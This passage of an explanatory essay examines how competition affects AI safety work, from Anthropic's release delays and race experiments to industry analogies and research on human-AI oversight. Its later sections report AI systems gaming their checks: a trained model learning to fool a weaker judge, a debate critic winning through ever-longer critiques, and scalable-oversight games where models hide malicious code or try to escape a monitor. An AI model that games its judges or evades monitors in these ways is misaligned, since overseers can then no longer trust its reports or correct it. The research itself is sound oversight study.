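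It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that a large index was adding the shares at the day's close, which forced some funds to buy them, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products in the autumn, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the shares began trading. The hold on some later models may have hurt the company more. Amodei has said that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably used up much of a several-month lead.

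The waiting period that Amodei announced at the same time is the closest thing in the record to a measurement of competitive pressure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of that on its own. Competition is the obvious explanation for the gap, and Reuters reads it that way, though it may not be the only one. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them, and a new rule is easier to test when it is short.

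In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Anthropic's offer to pace the frontier is far too small. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add about a year and a half. Neither figure accounts for safety researchers using the new model while capability researchers wait, which might be the part of the rule that helps oversight most.

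*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports Amodei's other examples of restraint, which include strict filters on biology questions, support for California's law and the Mythos delay. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, whose own list includes version 3.0, Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up its own research, and a remark by the company that "you can't do safety from second place". thezvi accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. The remark about second place is the most useful item on either list because it states the belief that connects competition to weaker promises. A company that thinks its safety work depends on being near the front will accept delays only while it expects to stay there.

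### What would settle the question

Outsiders mostly learn about decisions after a company has made them, and in the company's own words. They see when a model comes out but not when it was due. In the case of Anthropic's delay, Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Outsiders also can't see the pauses a company considered and rejected. A list of known delays therefore makes developers look more careful than a list of all the occasions for delay would.

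Competition also limits what outside reviewers can publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company's redactions in METR's study of its research speed make the study harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. The second reason is a safety argument and he may be right, but the redactions still leave the public unable to judge the forecasts on which Anthropic based its November announcement. Zinner found the announcement in the amended prospectus but no separate notice in the company's newsroom.

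It would help if developers published, for each major model, when outside and internal testers got access, which version they tested, how many hours people and automated systems spent on it, which problems remained unresolved, and when the model was released. A developer could also give an outside evaluator its planned training and release dates in advance, so that the evaluator could confirm any delay. Whenever the company shortened, postponed or waived a check, the person responsible would record the reason at the time, including any mention of a rival. The evaluator would need to see these notes but wouldn't have to publish them.

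With such records, researchers could compare the tests a company ran just after a rival's release with those it ran at quieter times. If tests usually lasted 40 days but only 15 in the weeks after a rival's launch, with no difference in automation, competition would be the likely cause. If tests always lasted 15 days, automation or a general staff shortage would be more plausible. The comparison would need several companies and a few years of records, because one company has too few launches for a firm answer and developers may release models at similar times for unrelated reasons.

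Developers have reasons to avoid keeping such notes. A company's written admission that it shortened a test because of a rival would help anyone suing it, and California is already suing OpenAI. If the law punished companies for honest notes but not for failing to keep any, fewer companies would write honest notes.

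## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

Company records don't yet show how much competition, rather than automation or staff shortages, has shortened safety work. Experiments can better isolate the effect of competition because researchers set the rules and record every choice. Evidence from older industries such as vehicle inspection and credit rating also helps, because researchers could compare how strict the checking was in markets with more and less competition.

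### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a simplified AI race that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran online. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited through a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each person played a company in a technology race against one other participant. Each round, both chose either Safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

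Unsafe also paid more in each round. Each player earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to whoever was further ahead at the end and was split if the players tied.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who won after choosing Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

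Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their appetite for risk did not detectably predict their choices.

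The share was higher in the 10% group, at 64%. But the researchers added this group after seeing how people in the other two behaved, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The three groups didn't differ significantly in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex.

The size of the prize probably explains why the level of risk mattered so little. Take a nine-round race in the 90% group, and compare a player who always chooses Safe with one who chooses Unsafe just once. The payoffs give these expected earnings:

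| | Rival always Safe | Rival Unsafe once |
|---|---|---|
| Player always Safe | 59 | 8.6 |
| Player Unsafe once | 99 | 54 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize from a rival who never does, with only a 10% chance of losing everything. If the rival chooses Unsafe once, a player can get a share of the prize only by doing the same. When the only options are never choosing Unsafe and choosing it once, the race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma even at the highest risk.

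Participants seem to have responded to this. Fernández Domingos and Han reanalyzed the data and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.4, which would turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into a 70% chance. They also report that people who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

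These results are exploratory, meaning the researchers had not predicted them but found them by searching the data afterwards. Such patterns can arise by chance, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. The finding about copying rivals is the more robust of the two. It appeared in every regression in the main analysis that tested for it, but was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

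The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this effect. In the detailed regressions, the effect appeared mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because earlier Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

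Even if a second experiment confirmed both findings, they would be only weak evidence about AI developers. Every participant had a rival, so nobody knows how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without one. A reckless player could also lose only their own earnings, whereas much of the harm from a reckless AI developer would fall on other people. That might make a company more reckless, because it wouldn't bear the harm itself, or it might make the people who work there more careful, because they don't want to hurt anyone. The experiment can't show which would happen. The players were also members of the public with two minutes for each decision and a couple of pounds at stake, while an AI developer has safety staff, lawyers and far more money to lose.

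The experiment is most useful as a test of the assumption, common in formal models of the race, that developers react to what their rivals do. The participants did seem to react to their rivals, with very little encouragement.

### Seeing a rival stop

Participants saw their rival's choice at the end of every round. AI companies see much less of what their rivals do, which may be one reason they find it hard to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and use a mathematical model to study why such a pause is difficult. They built it before the model discussed earlier,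 in which firms could slow down as well as stop.

Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Only the leading firm's technology affects this risk, which disappears once both firms have stopped. While the risk is low, each firm keeps going whatever the other does, but once it is high, each would rather stop if the other does too.

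If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends before its most dangerous stretch, but competition still carries it further. Suppose advancing adds 30% a year to a firm's profits by improving its product, and another 50% a year by taking customers from its rival. The firms may then continue until the yearly rate of disaster reaches 80%. If they could not take customers from each other, they would stop at 30%.

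Races are harder to stop when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm's future is worth 10 if both firms stop now, about 1.2 if both race forever, and about 0.7 if it stops alone and its rival never finds out. A firm that stops first is therefore relying on its rival to find out before disaster strikes. If the news takes more than 15 periods on average to reach the rival, stopping first is a bad choice at every date, so neither firm has reason to stop if it expects the other to race until disaster.

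The firms may also distrust each other. Each may suspect that its rival is the kind of firm that never stops, however great the danger. With an average delay of two periods, the formulas in the example give these results:

| Chance a firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until the disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Either both stop at once or both race until the disaster |
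| Above about 17% | Two willing firms are less and less likely to race forever as trust grows |

The thresholds are low because the example assumes a disaster rate of 1 per period, so a firm that keeps racing can expect catastrophe after about one period. With a rate of 0.6, the upper threshold rises from 17% to about 38%. Firms need more trust when the danger is smaller because racing is less obviously disastrous.

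Faster news of what a rival is doing doesn't always help firms stop racing. Two firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Fast news helps the firm that stops first, because its rival responds sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because each firm loses little by continuing briefly to check that the other has stopped. In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes longer than about 2.3 periods to arrive, they can still stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race. If it takes less than 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore do harm when trust is low.

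In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the model that a slowdown would need companies to share what they are developing and would need tools to verify what they share, much as nuclear arms control did. This is a reasonable reading, but the model contains no data, and nobody has measured how much AI developers trust one another. The model also assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. Developers disagree about that, and a rational company that thinks the danger is small will behave like one that never stops. Disagreement about risk could therefore block a pause even between companies that trust each other.

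### Vehicle inspections

Many US states leave vehicle emissions tests to private garages, so drivers choose who checks their cars. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. New York also fixes the price of the test, so garages there can attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. For each station, they counted the others within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional nearby station was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher, or about 0.09 after they accounted for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so 0.07 points is equivalent to about one in every 100 failures.

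Busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that competition for customers was raising pass rates. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. New stations, which still had to find customers, became more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. The effect was also stronger for older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate because the rules let them pass with more of their computers' self-checks incomplete. It was very small for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

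The estimate measures the effect of one more neighbour, and even a garage with no neighbour within two blocks has rivals a mile away. That effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies, using data from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Six neighbours would account for about six in 100 if each added as much as the last, but each adds less. Letting drivers choose their inspector probably did more damage than adding another inspector nearby.

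In 2010, New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 stations' licences and suspended 109, yet the leniency continued. Tighter limits may not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Their study concerns manipulation in general, not competition, but it shows that a stricter rule can achieve little when the people applying it have reasons to be lenient.

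### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors and regulators rely on the ratings, but the companies that borrow the money pay for them. Until the early 1970s, investors commonly paid instead. That arrangement declined as photocopiers spread and made it easy for one subscriber to share the ratings with others.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until Fitch grew. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In real estate its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, while in transport it barely moved. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences between industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to see how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded.

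Their ratings became more generous where Fitch gained market share, less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default on their debt. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with the riskier class of rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with the safer class. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

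Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the rating agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An accurate rating costs money now and brings in business later, so it is a worse investment if a rival may take that business anyway. They checked some other explanations and found that Fitch had not gained market share mainly in profitable industries or in those where debt was growing quickly. Defaults were also no harder to predict from companies' accounts than before.

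Even so, this result is less secure than the one for emissions tests. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, and found that it depends on which industry characteristics the analysis accounts for. Fitch may have grown in industries that would have received higher ratings anyway.

Competition doesn't always make assessors more generous. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and can soon check their short-term predictions, whereas a bond rating may concern a debt due in 10 or 20 years. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance, which found that the arrival of a second rating agency made ratings more informative.

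### Airlines

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that competes hard and stays safe. In 1978, the US Congress began letting airlines set their own fares and routes but left the safety rules in force, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. This is much rougher evidence than the figures for emissions tests, and it doesn't prove that competition did no harm, because aircraft and navigation were improving at the same time. But airlines didn't give up maintenance to pay for cheaper tickets, which is what would have happened in a simple race to the bottom.

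Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the public is most vulnerable to aviation failures, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators bear the main responsibility for preventing them. They explain that in such industries, mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and the public's low tolerance for risk give the responsible parties a reason to act. Crashes are also impossible to hide, and investigators publish their causes. An airline can't choose a lenient investigator the way a driver can choose a lenient garage.

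The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on independent safety checks. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, but the weakness was in the certification before release, part of which the US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do.

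### Which of these AI developers resemble

Competition did the most damage where the party under inspection chose or paid the inspector and failures took a long time to show. AI developers are in that position when they test their own models for rare, severe dangers. They decide which outside testers to invite, how long the testers get and which version of the model they see. Who picks and pays outside auditors will matter for the same reason. Like loan defaults, and unlike crashes, these dangers may also take years to appear, and until then a careless developer could look as good as a careful one.

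Some checks restrict the customer, as an emissions test does. An AI filter that refuses dangerous biology questions will also refuse some harmless ones, and an annoyed researcher can move to a competitor with a looser filter. Both companies could loosen their filters without anyone wanting less safety, by responding to the complaints that lead to cancelled subscriptions.

Other checks, such as supervision of the agents that firms buy, benefit customers, who soon notice when the checks fail. This is closer to the stock analysts' situation, and here competition probably makes developers more careful. The Hugging Face break-in was also a visible failure.

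A garage that passes a polluting car suffers almost nothing from the pollution, whereas a developer that causes a catastrophe may be destroyed by it. Developers also depend on their reputations much more than a small garage does. These are reasons to expect them to resist the pressure better than inspectors did. But the rating agencies depended on their reputations too, and an analyst quoted by Becker and Milbourn said that Standard & Poor's claimed its reputation mattered more than its revenues. If Becker and Milbourn are right, reputation offers less protection as competition reduces future profits. That could matter for AI companies, since none can be sure of keeping its customers when a rival releases a better model.

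AI also lacks most of the institutions that protect airline passengers. Saeri and colleagues describe AI's equivalents as "nascent or absent". They surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks. One was competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

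Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments did nothing new, the experts estimated, on average, a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk in the survey. Estimates for five other risks, including dangerous capabilities, stayed above 10% even with countermeasures.

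These numbers are opinions from a group that may be more worried than most. Many of the experts had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge. Saeri and colleagues add that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. "Catastrophe" was also a broad category that could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The drop to 7% suggests that the experts thought competitive pressure could be reduced. But the survey didn't specify the countermeasures, so each expert may have had different laws or agreements in mind.

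## Whether AI assistants help people judge the work of AI

Competition gives the people who check AI more cases and less time for each. An oversight assistant could relieve that pressure if it made their judgements quicker or more accurate. But a person with the assistant should also judge better than the AI would alone. If the AI does just as well by itself, a company under competitive pressure has little reason to keep the person.

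### Four ways to assist a judge

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work. Suppose an AI has written a program that calculates medicine doses from a patient's weight. The critic reads the request and the program, then lists possible faults and where they occur, for example that line 40 treats pounds as kilograms. The reviewer checks each line to see whether the fault is real. This saves the reviewer much of the searching, which is often the slow part. But a critic can invent faults, and a reviewer with a list may stop looking for faults that aren't on it.

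An evidence gatherer splits a statement into separate claims, searches for sources on each, and shows the person quotations. It can leave the verdict to the person, or it can add its own reasoning, verdict and confidence level.

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. The debaters reply to each other's arguments, usually for a few rounds, and then the judge picks a winner. Developers can also use debates in training by rewarding the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that the honest debater wins even when the judge couldn't have found the answer alone. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed.

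The last arrangement, which researchers call hybridisation, divides the cases between AI and people. The AI answers the same question many times, and the share of its answers that agree serves as its confidence. If 45 out of 50 agree, its confidence is 90% and the developer accepts the answer. If only 28 agree, the case goes to a person. This works only if the AI tends to have low confidence when it is wrong, and if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive.

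Most of these ideas predate today's agents. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and experiments with language models followed between 2022 and 2024. One found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In the first debate experiments, debate didn't make judges more accurate. In later ones it did when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but results were weaker when the judge could see everything. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics to find bugs in code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that reviewers preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also invented bugs, though a person and a critic working together invented fewer than the critic alone.

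### Google DeepMind's test on fact-checking

Fact-checking is a good test of these arrangements because people already find it difficult and researchers can usually establish the right answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given users, and had high-quality raters establish which were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its most common verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without the AI's help, were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several such people was right 80.6% of the time.

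The AI did worse than people when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of its verdicts agreed, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Giving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

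They then tried nine kinds of help on the unsure cases, with separate groups of raters. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help produced a statistically significant gain. The table shows why by separating the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong.

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
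|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, explains the "worse" entries. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. But they also accepted the AI's mistakes, so their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Raters who saw only quoted evidence had to reach a verdict themselves. They did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

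When the people handling the unsure cases had this evidence, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy, with about 167 mistakes in 1,918 sentences compared with 236 for the AI alone. Some of the gain over the unassisted split may come from practice, since the ratings with evidence came later and people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

By a third round with the same pool of raters, practice had raised the accuracy of unassisted individuals from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer gave them a detectable benefit, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Splitting the work between AI and people was still more accurate than using either alone, at 90.3%. A developer would have to keep retesting its assistants, because one that helps a new reviewer may mislead an experienced one.

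### The same methods on other tasks

Rishub Jain, the DeepMind study's first author, led two follow-up projects in 2026, with less encouraging results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on expert knowledge, long texts, facts and deception. Splitting the work between people and the OpenAI model GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect split would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right and it would get wrong.

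On the questions where the AI was least sure, seeing its two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised people's scores from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came where the AI's suggestion was right. Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into parts and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on any of the three deception tests. They suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

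The October follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), focused on safety. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included unsafe plans by AI agents and conversations in which an AI might be lying. The majority verdict of three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The people and Sonnet often made different mistakes. Showing people the AI's three most likely answers, with a reason for each, changed their overall score very little but greatly changed which items they got right. The results per 1,000 items are as follows.

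| | People right, without help | People right, with the AI's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 653 items the AI got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 items the AI got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 617 |

For oversight, the row for the AI's mistakes matters most, because those are the cases where a person can improve on the AI. The assisted group corrected 44% fewer of these mistakes. A method that divided each task into parts had a similar effect, even though it raised people's overall score to 64.5%. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with the three answers, and 84.9% with the divided task. A company that measured only overall accuracy could therefore see its reviewers' scores hold steady or rise with an assistant and not notice that they were catching fewer dangerous cases.

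Splitting the items between people and AI didn't help either. Across 260 combinations of task, method and confidence measure, even the best way of choosing between their answers averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two working alone.

These results may be too pessimistic about assistants in general. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI models scored below 70%, and their assistants couldn't search the web as DeepMind's could. They also didn't test evidence without a verdict, the kind of help that had worked best. But they found a good reason to keep people involved, which is that another AI is more likely than a person to repeat the first AI's mistakes. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either of two sources had it, people plus one AI would score about 78% or 79%, while Claude Sonnet plus Google's Gemini would score 74.9%.

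### Debates before human judges

Debate could reduce automation bias, because people can't defer to both AIs when they disagree. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

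These results favor debate over a single adviser, but the size of debate's gain is misleading. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The group that read debates began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. It finished about 9 points above the group with a single adviser, which is a useful difference but far from reliable oversight. Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

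Rhetoric can also sway the people judging a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs debate who was guilty in short detective stories and then rewrote one side's speeches. The rewrites added technical jargon, made the speeches longer, used logical fallacies or tried to make the judge's first impression stick. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, these tactics moved verdicts towards the side with the rewritten speeches by 8.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The sample was too small to tell which tactics worked.

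Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training would select tactics in much the same way, by rewarding whatever wins. If jargon helps a dishonest debater as much as an honest one, training will teach both to use it, and the judge will learn less from each debate.

### When the AI is far more capable than its overseer

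People and AI had similar overall scores in some of these tests. An overseer of self-improving AI could be much further behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight weakens as that gap grows. They had AI models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from getting away with something. They then gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

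1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, about 24% when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings apply to one game only, so Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, to measure general ability. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play properly, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays as well as possible. If the opponent's rating rises more steeply with general ability than the overseer's, oversight gets harder as both improve.

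In the first of four games, Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In the second, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In the third, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. In the fourth, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it. More capable models were much better at judging debates but no better at winning them. In the hidden-code game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the defender. More capable attackers were more likely to write malicious code that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

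Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens when oversight proceeds in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, as in the plan for agents to assess their own successors. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, both improve at the same rate as they become more capable, and the AI to be checked is 400 points more capable than the overseer. Checking it directly works half the time, because the AI's extra ability cancels the overseer's advantage. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps works 76% of the time, so both work 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, the figure falls to 56%, because each step adds another chance of failure. More steps help only when the task favours the overseer. If the overseer had no advantage, direct checking would work 9% of the time and checking in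 two steps only 6%.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the escape game. All four fell further as the gap grew. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time in debate, so the rate there is barely better than chance. The figures are extrapolations from simple games in which researchers told the models to deceive, and the models are now old. They are more useful as an example of how oversight might be measured than as a prediction of how a current developer's checks would perform.

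Experiments from 2026 partly revise this picture. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an AI solved programming problems or logic puzzles, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker AI judged it. The critic made the judge significantly more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. A capable AI can therefore make a weak judge more accurate if its role is to help the judge. However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the experiments used problems whose answers a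 program can check.

Training a model against a judge tests the judge harder than asking it for a single verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging AI as judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, so it was learning to fool the judge. When a second copy of the model earned rewards for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the real answers.

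An even weaker judge was easier to fool, as Engels and colleagues' work would suggest, but an extra round of debate made up for it. The critic also cheated. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of cheating unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated faults.

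### Training assistants on answers a computer can check

Many of these experiments used general-purpose models with suitable instructions as assistants. Jacob Steinhardt, co-founder of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, thinks this will never be enough, because a general chatbot becomes better than people at oversight only when AI is better than people at most things, which is too late. He proposes building specialised assistants that are far better than people at particular oversight tasks long before AI is that capable in general.

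This requires a lot of training data, and Steinhardt thinks oversight can supply it because many of its tasks are hard to do but easy to check. For example, it is difficult to find a conversation in which a model encourages a user to harm themselves, but fairly easy to recognize one. A developer can therefore let an assistant make millions of attempts, score each automatically and reward the successes. AI improved quickly at coding and mathematics in the same way.

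He gives two main examples from Transluce's work. In one, researchers trained an assistant to write messages that provoke bad behaviour from another model, and a third model judged the replies. A search of more than 40 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) found cases of self-harm advice, anger at the user and encouragement of delusions.

The other assistant wrote explanations of what activates individual neurons, the small units inside a model. To score each explanation, the researchers had another model use it to predict when the neuron would be active, then compared the predictions with the neuron's actual activity. A model with 8 billion parameters that they trained on these scores wrote better explanations than GPT-4, a much larger general model. The explanations also helped them work out why many models treated 9.11 as larger than 9.8.

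If specialised training can beat general ability, an organisation wouldn't need to own one of the most capable models to do good oversight. Outside groups could build oversight tools without competing to develop such models, and without a developer's interest in a favourable result. That would weaken the argument that a company has to keep its models among the most capable to do useful safety work.

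The proposal is least convincing where checking is difficult. An assistant can learn to find obvious cheating from automatic scores, but those scores may also miss a cheat subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt answers that complicated behaviour may break down into simpler parts that a program can check, but this has not yet been shown. The small model's better performance than GPT-4 is good evidence for specialised training, but the task was narrow and had a clear measure of success.

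Developers would also have to decide whether to train models against the assistants or only inspect finished models with them. Training a model against an assistant that detects deception could teach the model to evade detection, as Christiano warns about penalties for cheating. Using the assistant only for inspection keeps its findings more trustworthy but does less to improve the models. Companies face the same choice when they use an assistant to monitor agents at work by reading their logs.

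### AI agents that study supervision

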